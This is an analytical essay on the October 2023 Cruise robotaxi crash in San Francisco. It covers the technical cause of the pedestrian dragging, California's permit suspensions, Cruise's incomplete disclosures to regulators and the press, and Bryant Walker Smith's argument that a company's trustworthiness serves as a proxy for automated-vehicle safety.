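# Bryant Walker Smith on the 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash and company trustworthiness

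## The crash, the permit suspension and Smith's place in the debate

Bryant Walker Smith is a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specializes in automated driving. He also holds a courtesy appointment in the university's engineering college and worked as a transportation engineer before becoming a lawyer. He coauthored the levels of driving automation, the widely used scale that sorts vehicles by how much of the driving a machine does. He is an affiliate scholar at the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. According to the center's biographical page, *Bryant Walker Smith*, he has advised cities, states, countries and the United Nations, testified before a US Senate committee, drafted a model law on automated driving, and in 2012 taught the first law course on the subject. He has also been an expert witness for the State of California, in a case the page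 does not name. His article "The Trustworthy Company" is forthcoming in the *Georgetown Law Journal*.

In October 2023, that mix of law and engineering made him an obvious person to interview about Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis, vehicles that carry passengers for hire with no human driver on board. One of them had dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California had accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. When Daniel Vock interviewed him for Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount* (2023), Smith called the alleged withholding "far more serious" than how the vehicle had behaved after the crash. That ranking is surprising, since the vehicle had hurt someone and the alleged withholding, on its face, had not. Whether it is right depends in part on how badly the vehicle performed.

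Three agencies regulated Cruise. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying automated vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, investigates defects and handles recalls. San Francisco had no say over the permits, although its officials and emergency crews had long complained that Cruise vehicles stopped unexpectedly and blocked fire trucks. In August 2023 state regulators let the robotaxi companies expand anyway. Seven days later, according to Michigan Public (2023), a Cruise vehicle collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, and the DMV then told the company to halve its fleet in the city.

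### The crash of October 2, 2023

Most of what is known about the crash comes from data Cruise supplied. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause and filed a redacted copy of the firm's analysis with the CPUC (Cruise 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reworked the material into a single timeline and drew harsher conclusions. He advises readers to assume that the documents put Cruise in the best available light.

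At about 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, with a human-driven Nissan Sentra in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars started across the intersection. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

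She tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof and landed in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet in front of it. The robotaxi was traveling at 18.4 mph. Its automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive without a human supervising in real time) sent the first steering and braking commands about half a second later, a quarter of a second before impact. The front bumper struck her at 18.6 mph, the left front wheel ran over her, and the robotaxi stopped with her underneath 1.78 seconds after the impact.

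That stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. The robotaxi then began pulling over to the roadside and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Its top speed was 7 mph according to the DMV and 7.7 mph according to Exponent. Her body resisted the motion so strongly that a wheel spun. The system treated the mismatch between wheel speeds as a fault in the vehicle's movement and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman notes that without that fault, the maneuver might have continued for up to 100 feet. Firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free her.

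### Why the vehicle moved again

Cruise had designed its vehicles to choose among several responses to a collision. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the software's Collision Detection Subsystem detects the collision and selects the response. In many cases the vehicle would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Either way, the aim was to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable state that an automated vehicle is meant to reach after a failure or crash. Koopman thinks the term overstates the safety of that state, because the engineering standard that defines it requires a stable stop but does not guarantee that the risk is minimal.

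On October 2 the subsystem chose the wrong response because it had the woman's position wrong. To locate an impact, it looked up the positions of tracked objects in the moment before contact. She lay so close to the front of the robotaxi that the vehicle's body hid her from the lidar (laser-based sensors), except for one raised leg that pointed toward the next lane. The software placed her beside the vehicle and recorded a side impact. Cruise had programmed the vehicle to respond to a side impact by moving to the outermost lane and stopping there, a milder response than an emergency stop.

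The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. Exponent treats the software's misreading of the crash as a side impact as the root cause of the dragging, and the map error as a contributing factor. It found no broken sensor and no software fault in the narrow sense, but the design was inadequate for the situation.

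The system never recognized that a person was under the vehicle. It had tracked her for 38 seconds before the impact, though intermittently toward the end, and last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. It braked because something was in the road ahead. Afterwards, her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman argues that this history should have been enough to keep the vehicle still until a human had looked. Cruise's remote assistance staff were connected to its video and audio within five seconds, but the dragging had already begun. Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic had pushed Cruise toward a design that cleared the lane first. Exponent, Cruise's own consultant, concedes that an attentive human driver would have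 noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The first impact is harder to judge. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid it even by reacting to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it either. Koopman, using figures from the same analysis, replies that braking immediately when the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented contact. He may be right, but the margin was thin. At 18.4 mph a vehicle covers 27 feet a second, and a hard stop at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity takes about 14 feet. That leaves about 7 feet, or a quarter of a second, for the software to react and the brakes to engage.

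His criticism of the preceding seconds is stronger. The robotaxi accelerated during the entire 2.6 seconds that the woman was crossing its lane because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Almost five seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for this. A vehicle that had slowed at either point would have had far more room. The defense of Cruise's technology is therefore respectable for the moment when the woman landed in front of the robotaxi, weaker for the approach, and almost nonexistent for the dragging.

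### The DMV's two grounds

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits in separate orders. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which ended commercial service, describes the crash and a meeting the next day, October 3, between Cruise and state officials. The DMV wrote that the video Cruise showed at the meeting ended when the vehicle first stopped, and that nobody from the company disclosed that the vehicle had moved again. The department learned of the pullover maneuver from another government agency and received the remaining footage on October 13.

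The order gives two grounds, each tied to its own regulation:

- **Unsafe performance.** The DMV may suspend a permit when it determines that a manufacturer's vehicles "are not safe for the public's operation." The pullover maneuver had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. From this the DMV inferred, in cautious wording, that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely in incidents involving a pedestrian.
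- **Misrepresentation.** The DMV may also suspend a manufacturer that has "misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology. Here the department alleged an omission and no false statement: Cruise had "failed to disclose" the pullover maneuver on October 3.

Unlike Smith in his interview, the DMV did not rank the two grounds. But it treated the second as a safety matter too, writing that the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the vehicles and so put the public at risk. A regulator that relies on a company's own recordings to learn what a vehicle did cannot easily separate the company's candor from the vehicle's safety. On this point the order is close to Smith's position.

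The California DMV's second order (2023) suspended the permit for testing without a driver, which required a different legal basis. The robotaxi in the crash was operating under the commercial permit, so the department argued that test vehicles might well behave the same way. It addressed Cruise's silence on October 3 under a rule about any "act or omission" that makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and the order does not cite misrepresentation as such.

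Both suspensions took effect immediately and had no set end, according to *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the commercial permit and 60 days on the testing permit, but a request would not pause either suspension. The company kept its permit to test with a safety driver. To get the suspended permits back, it had to give the DMV, among other things, an analysis of the crash's root cause and an explanation of why it had not initially shared complete and unedited data. The CPUC followed within a day. It suspended Cruise's permission to carry members of the public, whether or not they paid, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

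### Cruise's first defense

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, published a reply 21 minutes after the DMV's email arrived. He acknowledged that the vehicle had pulled the woman forward about 20 feet, and wrote that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video," which contradicted the DMV's account of October 3. Piedmont Exedra's *Two state agencies ground Cruise driverless cars for public safety* (2023) reported that the company planned to use the crash in simulations so that its vehicles could better determine whether to pull over or stay in place.

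Cruise also defended the driving in a statement that Route Fifty quoted, saying the vehicle had reacted within 460 milliseconds, "faster than most human drivers," and had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact." The 460-millisecond figure roughly matches the later reconstruction if measured from when the woman entered the robotaxi's lane. The braking claim is misleading, because the robotaxi had slowed by only half a mile an hour when it hit her and braked hard only after contact.

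Cruise also argued that California's rules required its vehicles to achieve a minimal risk condition after a collision. But the robotaxi had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the programmed maneuver was supposed to take it, and no rule required it to leave that spot. Exponent later found that it moved again because its system had misread the impact and relied on a faulty map.

### The end of the robotaxi service

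Three days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless operations in every city. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that the company said it wanted to rebuild public trust but still disputed the DMV's account of the video. Cruise later stopped its supervised driving as well.

In early November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, with an update that would have kept the robotaxi stationary on October 2. Cruise estimated that without the update a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Krisher (2023), in *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*. Its vehicles had driven a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such crash over that distance is about 40 percent at the higher rate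 and about 5 percent at the lower. One crash is weak evidence, but it fits the higher rate better.

Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce on December 14. In late January 2024, it apologized in *Cruise Releases Third-Party Findings Regarding October 2* for breaching the trust of regulators and the public. By then, Vogt had resigned and other senior managers had left. Koopman wrote that year that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations.

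On December 10, 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand the service and an increasingly competitive market. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016 and expected to save $1 billion a year, according to Mathews (2024), in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*. Until that day, Cruise had said it was committed to relaunching and had been testing again in Houston and other cities. GM merged Cruise's engineers with its own and turned to driver assistance for personal cars.

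## Smith's argument that a company's trustworthiness stands in for safety

When Smith ranked Cruise's alleged withholding above the dragging, he was applying an argument he had made for years. Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, told a US Senate committee that the best proxy for the safety of automated vehicles is the trustworthiness of the companies that develop and deploy them. In his view, people who cannot yet measure a vehicle's safety should look at the company instead.

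### How the argument runs

Smith's argument starts from the claim that a robotaxi isn't "driverless", because the company drives it through its automated driving system and the staff who assist it remotely. In slides for a talk in Ottawa, Smith (2019) describes an automated vehicle that comes upon a crash and stops until someone at a monitoring center sketches a path, which the vehicle then follows using its own sensors. If the driver must be either the human or the machine, lawyers could argue for a long time about whether that person is a remote driver. If the company is the driver, the answer matters little, since the person and the software both act for it. The slides also describe a legal version of this idea, in which a company identifies itself to the state, vouches that its vehicle can obey the traffic code, and counts as the legal driver until a human deliberately ends automated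 operation.

Smith infers from this premise that an automated vehicle is "only as safe as the companies responsible for it." Calling the company the driver establishes who answers for the driving, but not what makes the driving good or bad. The inference also requires that the driving depend heavily on the company's continuing choices about software, updates, staffing and where the vehicles may go. It did in the October 2 crash, where Cruise had programmed the response that dragged the pedestrian, and the remote staff who connected too late to prevent it worked for Cruise.

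The next premise is that safety is hard to establish before deployment. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, wrote that establishing it directly takes "literally millions of miles" of real-world driving. For rare crashes, it can take tens or hundreds of millions. If a certain kind of crash happens on average once every 10 million miles, the chance of driving N million miles without one is e^(−N/10), which falls to 5 percent only at about 30 million miles. Cruise estimated that crashes like the one on October 2 happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To rule out the higher rate with 95 percent confidence, the company would have needed about 30 million miles without such a crash, roughly six times what its fleet had driven. To rule out the lower rate, it would have needed about 300 million. Software also changes along the way, so the early miles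 may be weak evidence about the current version.

Smith's last point is that companies know more than outsiders. In his October 2023 interview with Route Fifty, he said that only the companies have "the expertise and the data and the resources" to explain what they are doing and why it is reasonably safe. He added that a company's decision to put a vehicle on public roads probably reveals more about its confidence and appetite for risk than about what the vehicle can do. But outsiders can assess a company's integrity in advance, so he would have them start there. Applying this to Cruise, he said that if companies are not trustworthy, "they don't have any business testing on our roads."

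### The argument before Cruise

Smith had set out this standard years before the Cruise crash. In *Two New Year's resolutions for developers of automated vehicles*, Smith (2016) urged every serious developer to publish what he called a public safety case. A safety case is a developer's argument, supported by evidence, that its system is reasonably safe. Smith wanted the public version to explain how the developer defines reasonable safety, how it will satisfy itself that its system meets that definition, and how it will keep the system safe over its lifetime. He wrote that a developer whose system was too immature for such an account should say so, because that would also be useful to know.

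By June 2019, four years before the San Francisco crash, Smith had written down nearly the same argument he would later use to judge Cruise. In the Ottawa slides, he cited Uber's 2018 crash, in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona, then claimed that automated vehicles are only as safe as their companies. He told audiences to focus less on technologies and more on the companies behind them. In comments excerpted in Stanford CIS's *What the autonomous vehicles industry should learn from the Boeing 737 Max*, he suggested that people ask whether they trust the regulators as well as the companies.

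### The test of a trustworthy company

Smith's one-page summary, *The Trustworthy Company*, sets out three duties, each with three parts. A trustworthy company:

1. Shares its safety philosophy by explaining
   - what it is doing
   - why it believes this to be reasonably safe
   - why the public can believe it
2. Makes a promise to the public that
   - it markets only what it reasonably believes to be safe
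   - it will be candid about its limitations and failures
   - it will make things right when it fails
3. Keeps that promise by
   - appropriately managing public expectations
   - supervising the entire product lifecycle
   - mitigating harms promptly, fully and publicly

The test contains no crash rate or minimum mileage, so outsiders must decide for themselves whether a company "reasonably" believes in its own system. Smith gives more guidance on spotting failure. *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, his undated slide deck, lists five ways for a company to betray the public: exaggerating claims, misrepresenting evidence, leaving technologies without updates, abusing litigation, and requiring victims to keep quiet as a condition of settlement. An outsider can detect several of these without engineering knowledge. Smith gives the example of a company that calls its system "full self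 driving," and asks why the public should trust the company's use of the word "safe" if it cannot trust its use of that name.

The test includes the product lifecycle because, as Smith likes to say, safety is a marriage and not a wedding. A vehicle can stay on the road for decades, outlasting both the federal standards that applied when it was new and the company that built it. A single test or approval at the start therefore establishes little about its long-term safety, and the safety case has to change as the developer learns.

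Before deployment, Smith asks for reasonable confidence that the developer is worthy of trust. After a failure, he asks whether the system drove at least as safely as a human would have in the same maneuver, at least as safely as a comparable automated system, and more safely than the last system that failed. The third requirement becomes stricter with every failure in the industry. Cruise's vehicle failed the first when it dragged the pedestrian, as even Cruise's consultant Exponent in effect conceded.

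Candor is no less important under the later standard. Smith told the Senate that outsiders can evaluate a vehicle's performance after a crash only if the relevant data are available and credible. A company that withholds footage also interferes with that evaluation, which was the DMV's complaint about Cruise. This interference is the best support for Smith's ranking, because engineers can fix a fault revealed by a bad maneuver, but withholding footage makes it harder for anyone else to find that fault or the next one.

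### Trusted and trustworthy

In January 2024, Smith distinguished public trust in a company from trustworthiness, which depends on the company's own conduct. Cruise had just released a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it had hired to review its response to the crash. In the report, the firm wrote of a need to "restore trust and credibility." Cruise had earlier promised to "rebuild public trust," and the *New York Times* had repeated the phrase. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith asked everyone to stop saying this because it implied that Cruise had been trusted and then lost that trust. He wanted to know what Cruise must do to earn trust.

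"Rebuild" described attitudes accurately enough, since state regulators had let Cruise expand less than two months before the crash and people were riding in its vehicles. Smith objects that the phrase treats this confidence as something Cruise had earned. It also suggests that public relations could fix the problem, because a company can win back confidence without changing its conduct.

His 2019 slides give other reasons for setting opinion aside: people are fickle, what they say about automated vehicles may not match what they do, and marketing will sway them. A month before the crash, JURIST's *Federal Action Is Needed to Maintain Trust in Automated Vehicle Technology* (2023) similarly argued that the industry as a whole earns trust through its conduct, not by loudly insisting that it is trustworthy. Companies still tend to state the goal in terms of attitudes. In *Written Testimony*,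 Peña (2026), chief safety officer of Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, told the Senate committee that Waymo aims to be "the world's most trusted driver," a goal it could pursue by deserving trust or by advertising well.

### Two invented companies

Two imaginary companies show what the proxy can do. The first has a weak system and is open about it. It has driven 200,000 miles with safety drivers on board, publishes every failure, and admits that its software often misses people lying in the road. To pass Smith's test, it must also keep a human at the wheel, because a trustworthy company markets only what it reasonably believes to be safe, so openness alone is not enough. The company's candor lets a regulator believe its account of how unsafe the system is, but does not make the system safe.

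The second company's robotaxis have driven five million miles without a serious injury, but the company gives regulators only the information the law requires. Its record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even if its vehicles caused a serious injury once every 10 million miles on average, they would still have about a 61 percent chance of reaching five million without one. A regulator would also want to know who compiled the record.

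Smith would keep the secretive company off the road, but if its vehicles were safer than human drivers, excluding them would lead to avoidable deaths. He recognizes this danger more than most critics of the industry, since he told the Senate that people should be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving." He has to argue that nobody outside can tell which of several secretive companies has the safe vehicle, which is a good defense while the evidence is thin. This defense also suggests that "proxy" is slightly the wrong word, because a company's trustworthiness determines how far others can rely on its evidence but is a much weaker guide to how safe the vehicle is.

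### Objections to the proxy

The argument looks circular, because outsiders judge a company's candor largely from what it discloses, and so cannot tell a company that hides its failures well from one that has none. Smith replies that safety data must be "available and verifiable" and must cover failures as well as successes. Others can also discover what a company conceals. The DMV learned of Cruise's pullover maneuver from another agency. Smith's other example is a 2019 crash in which a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance system killed one person and seriously injured another. Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data on the crash. An independent computer expert then recovered the data from a module in the car, and Tesla acknowledged that it also had them on its servers.

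Outsiders can learn a great deal about a company from one exposed omission like this. But both omissions came to light after someone had been hurt, and Tesla's took years to emerge. Smith needs a measure that works before deployment, when the circularity is only partly resolved.

A company might also fake good character. In an article on corporate character that is not about Smith, University of Iowa law professor Diamantis (2019) considers whether character traits are easy to fake. Smith could best answer that his test demands difficult behavior. Writing a slogan about safety is easy, while publishing failures, compensating victims without buying their silence and updating old vehicles for decades are hard. A company that did all of this insincerely would still protect the public. But a young company has had little occasion to do any of it. It can write an excellent safety philosophy before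 its first serious crash, and nobody will know whether it keeps its promise until doing so becomes difficult.

A company can also be honest but incompetent, sincerely believing in a bad system. Smith's test partly covers this, since the belief must be reasonable and the company must supervise its product. An earlier, undated slide deck, also titled *The Trustworthy Company*, went further by listing nine traits, including competence and "substantiation," which meant basing beliefs on sufficient evidence. Smith used a narrower definition in his 2026 testimony, equating trustworthiness with integrity.

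Smith has to choose whether trustworthiness includes competence or only integrity. Integrity alone leaves out much of what makes a vehicle safe. But if trustworthiness includes competence, regulators have to judge the engineering, which is the task the proxy was supposed to make easier. The broader meaning is better, and it still saves some work. A regulator who cannot predict a crash rate can ask which hazards a developer considered, what it assumed and whether its conclusions follow. Smith recommends questions of this kind in his slides.

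A case from Smith's 2026 answers shows why those questions matter. In December 2025, Waymo vehicles added to gridlock in San Francisco when requests for help at intersections with dead traffic signals overwhelmed the company's remote staff. Smith gave Waymo credit for publicly explaining what had happened and what it was changing. But the company had not prepared for this kind of failure, even though a federal advisory committee, of which Smith was vice-chair, had warned of it a year earlier.

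### Robotaxi crash data in 2026

The most serious challenge to using trustworthiness as a proxy for safety comes from statistics published long after Cruise left the business. The publications that reported them were not responding to Smith, but the figures bear directly on his premise that safety is hard to measure. At the February 2026 Senate hearing where Smith testified, Peña said that over more than 100 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had been 10 times less likely than human drivers to be in a serious injury collision, and 12 times less likely to be in one that injured a pedestrian, CBS News reported.

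In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published a study of Waymo's crash rate. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study covered roughly 50 million miles and found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo published larger numbers in September. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reported that Waymo's robotaxis had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been, with a wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo put the reduction at 82 percent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Together, the two figures imply that the robotaxis had about 185 injury crashes where human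 drivers would have had about 1,025, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Waymo also claimed a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

Waymo's safety can now largely be measured directly, without relying on trustworthiness as a proxy. Smith said that establishing safety takes millions of miles, and Waymo has driven hundreds of millions, enough that a crash type occurring once every 10 million miles would have happened about 27 times. He nevertheless told the Senate that trustworthiness was the best proxy for the safety of automated vehicles in general. His argument would have been stronger had he added that the proxy matters less as independently checked mileage accumulates.

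Part of Smith's argument still applies to Waymo. The September figures are the company's own, and Loupia cautions that they depend on the method behind them. The IIHS result comes from an outside analyst, but Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, warned that crash data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) also singled out Austin as an exception to the July result. A good average can also hide a rare and terrible failure. A crash type that occurred once every 100 million miles would have happened about three times in Waymo's whole record, too few to measure well.

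Waymo's record proves that safe automated driving is possible, but it doesn't prove that a new company's vehicles are safe. A developer with a hundred vehicles and no history still has to persuade regulators with its own evidence, as Cruise had to when it had driven about five million miles.

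## What Cruise disclosed, and why Smith called it deception

Smith called the alleged withholding "far more serious" than the vehicle's conduct in October 2023, when Cruise was still denying the allegation. He did not treat it as proved. He told Route Fifty that officials in other states might ask why Cruise deserved "any benefit of the doubt, given the allegations" against it.

Most of the evidence came out on January 25, 2024, when Cruise filed the Quinn report with the CPUC. Quinn Emanuel had collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It interviewed no regulators, so where Cruise and an agency disagree about a meeting, the report mostly gives the recollections of people at Cruise. The best evidence is the messages that employees sent each other at the time, many of which embarrass Cruise, the firm's client.

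### Who knew about the dragging

Some people working for Cruise saw signs of the dragging on the night of the crash. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, and noticed blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi finally stopped. According to notes from an internal Cruise review, one remote assistance operator said "you could see and hear the bumps," and another saw the vehicle already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that this information reached anyone in senior leadership that night.

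Cruise's first press statement, at 12:53 a.m. on October 3, may therefore have been honest. The company explained that a human driver had hit the woman first, but it did not mention the pullover maneuver. It was correcting a real error, since early news stories had blamed the robotaxi alone and the fire department's announcement had left out the Nissan.

Cruise learned of the dragging before it met with any regulator. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in an online channel with 77 employees that the vehicle had driven another one or two car lengths after stopping. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was underneath at the time, and Wood replied that he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the movement was discussed. At 6:28 a.m. employees received a link to a 45-second recording from nine cameras, which Quinn Emanuel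 calls the Full Video and which shows the dragging. Senior leaders talked about it at 6:45 a.m.

However, some Cruise employees knew less than others. The chief legal officer said he still did not know about the dragging when he left the DMV meeting. The vice president for global government affairs said she first noticed the second movement while showing the video to an adviser to San Francisco's mayor. Two employees first saw the full video during the day's last briefing, along with the officials they were briefing.

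### What each audience saw and heard

Cruise's audiences came away with very different accounts:

| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging | When they got the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A 21-second clip that ended before the dragging | Nothing; it told some that the vehicle came to "a complete stop" | Cruise never showed it to them |
| NHTSA | The full video, but the dragging did not play | Nothing at the October 3 meeting or in the first two written reports | October 3, 1:40 p.m. |
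| DMV | Disputed | Nothing on October 3 | October 13 |
| CPUC | Nothing on October 3; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered a video | Nothing on October 3; later written answers mentioned the pullover but not the dragging | October 19 |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | Confirmed it when they asked | Saw it on October 3 |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's team discussed the dragging openly. According to notes, a company lawyer considered it the "biggest issue candidly." The team planned to play the full video, so that nobody could accuse it of "hiding the ball," and then wait for questions. Employees told Quinn Emanuel that "the video speaks for itself" was a common theme.

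Wood played the video over his home internet connection, and the picture froze and went blank. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody described the missing part. Afterwards, a Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the vehicle moved again. He said Cruise would send the complete version and that he expected questions about it.

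Cruise sent the video at 1:40 p.m. At 2:37 p.m. it filed the one-day crash report that NHTSA requires. It omitted the dragging, although NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging had drafted the report and sent it for approval to several people, including the lawyer who had noticed the video cutting out. The edits included changing "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her. In its ten-day report, Cruise again omitted the dragging and stated that there were no updates. It first included the dragging in a crash report to NHTSA on November 3, after GM had urged it to.

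The DMV maintains that the video it saw on October 3 ended at the robotaxi's first stop. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full version, or tried to, but that the connection may well have failed at the crucial point. Most Cruise participants remembered the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, the meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive.

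When Cruise met with city officials that afternoon, the video ran without trouble this time, and an official asked whether it showed the car moving while the woman was under it. A Cruise employee who had not known about the movement compared seeing it to a "jolt of lightning." If the DMV and highway patrol officials had seen the same footage clearly, it is hard to believe that all of them would have missed the movement, even if, as some Cruise participants recalled, shocked officials looked away. But the argument over which file Wood opened matters less than it seems to because, as Quinn Emanuel itself points out, Cruise indisputably did not tell the DMV that day about the dragging.

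Cruise's representative telephoned Ashlyn Kong, the CPUC's lead analyst on automated vehicles. In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong (2023) swore that he told her the vehicle had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance, and that he did not offer her any footage. He told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered the full video and she had declined. Internal messages support his account, including one written on October 10, before the dispute began. A second analyst, Dilgassa (2023), swore that Cruise sent her footage only in answer to a formal request. Even by Cruise's account, its representative was following talking points that omitted the dragging when he called, almost nine hours after Wood's message.

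Cruise was least forthcoming with reporters. During the night, its communications team had drafted a statement for them: "The AV came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." The vehicle did stop, but for less than a tenth of a second before dragging the pedestrian. Cruise kept giving reporters the statement well into the afternoon of October 3, and several outlets published it. By then, senior members of the communications team knew about the dragging.

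### Smith's post of January 2024

Smith responded to the Quinn report in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. "Regardless of what happened" with the agencies, he wrote, it had been clear for months that Cruise misled the public, and "at some point along the timeline, this became intentional." The charge he had commented on in October was that Cruise withheld information from regulators. The charge of intentionally misleading the public is easier to prove, because a bad connection cannot explain what Cruise told reporters.

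Smith relies on two facts in the report. Cruise specifically decided not to update its first statement, and its vice president for communications wrote that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press." He responds that Cruise had already shared something with the press.

That answer is the core of Smith's case, and it is a good one. A company that has said nothing about a crash may be entitled to stay silent. But if a company gives an incomplete account and then learns what is missing, it knows that people believe something false because of what it told them, and staying silent lets them go on believing it. Smith writes of "what had become a lie by omission," and the word "become" leaves open the possibility that Cruise was honest at 12:53 a.m.

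The report shows more precisely than Smith does when the omission became deliberate. At the 6:45 a.m. meeting, Vogt and others, including the communications chief, discussed whether to add the dragging to the press statement. The leadership team decided against it because, one participant recalled, Cruise "would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement." Another employee wrote that leaders were leaning towards not sharing "unless we're backed into a corner." From that morning on, senior people at Cruise knew the public account was wrong by omission and chose not to correct it.

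"Lie by omission" may even be too mild, because Cruise kept repeating the line about the complete stop. On October 5, a *Forbes* reporter asked Cruise directly about the dragging and asked to see the video, and Cruise decided not to respond. It removed the line from its script only on October 13, when one of its lawyers wrote, "I don't think we can say this."

Smith is more cautious about Vogt. He notes that Quinn Emanuel did not expressly implicate the chief executive in the decision not to correct the statement, but that Vogt had earlier ordered that nothing be shared with the media without his approval. The firm did say that Vogt was part of the discussion, though it attributed the decision to the leadership team as a whole.

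### What Smith found wrong with the report

Smith thought Quinn Emanuel had gathered compelling details about how Cruise deceived the public, but had drawn too mild a conclusion from them. The firm did call Cruise's treatment of the media "untrue and inappropriate." But when it considered intent, it addressed only whether Cruise meant to mislead regulators, not the public.

He also objected to how little the firm wrote about GM, which was its client along with Cruise. The firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not quote GM's. It wrote that Cruise disclosed the dragging in its November 3 report "at the urging of GM," but not who at GM urged it. The little it wrote about GM was flattering, and it did not say whether anyone there knew earlier or what they did about it.

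Missing interviews also weakened Quinn Emanuel's investigation. After Cruise's December layoffs, some of the people the firm wanted to question were no longer available or chose not to talk. The firm did not consider their evidence essential. But they included the two remote operators mentioned in the internal notes and four contractors who had been at the scene, who were among the people best placed to say what Cruise knew before it issued its first statement. Their absence doesn't affect Smith's main charge, which depends on what happened after 6:45 a.m., but it makes it less certain that the first statement was innocent.

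Smith's last complaint was that Cruise had redacted the engineering analysis attached to the report, blacking out even the number of exterior cameras on the vehicle. He accepted that competitors might want such details but still thought that hiding more information was "an especially bad look" under the circumstances. It is hard to see what harm disclosing the camera count would do, though Cruise may have had better reasons for other redactions.

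At the end of the post, Smith worried that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" had become shorthand for the whole affair. He said this was as "unjustifiably incomplete" as Cruise's first statement. The phrase leaves out the driver who hit the woman and fled, the company's attempt to cover up its system's failure, and the tens of thousands of people who die on American roads each year. He called the automated driving system's failure "concerning" and each of these other things "outrageous," the same ranking he had given in October.

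The warning is fair, but the comparison with Cruise goes too far. People who use the shorthand are compressing facts that anyone can look up, whereas Cruise withheld a fact that reporters could not easily discover.

### Poor judgment and a bad connection

Cruise's best defense came from Quinn Emanuel, which blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm concluded that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. It thought it implausible that Cruise would send the full video to NHTSA on October 3 while trying to hide it from the DMV. Cruise had also shown the video to city officials that day, and they might well have told the state about the dragging.

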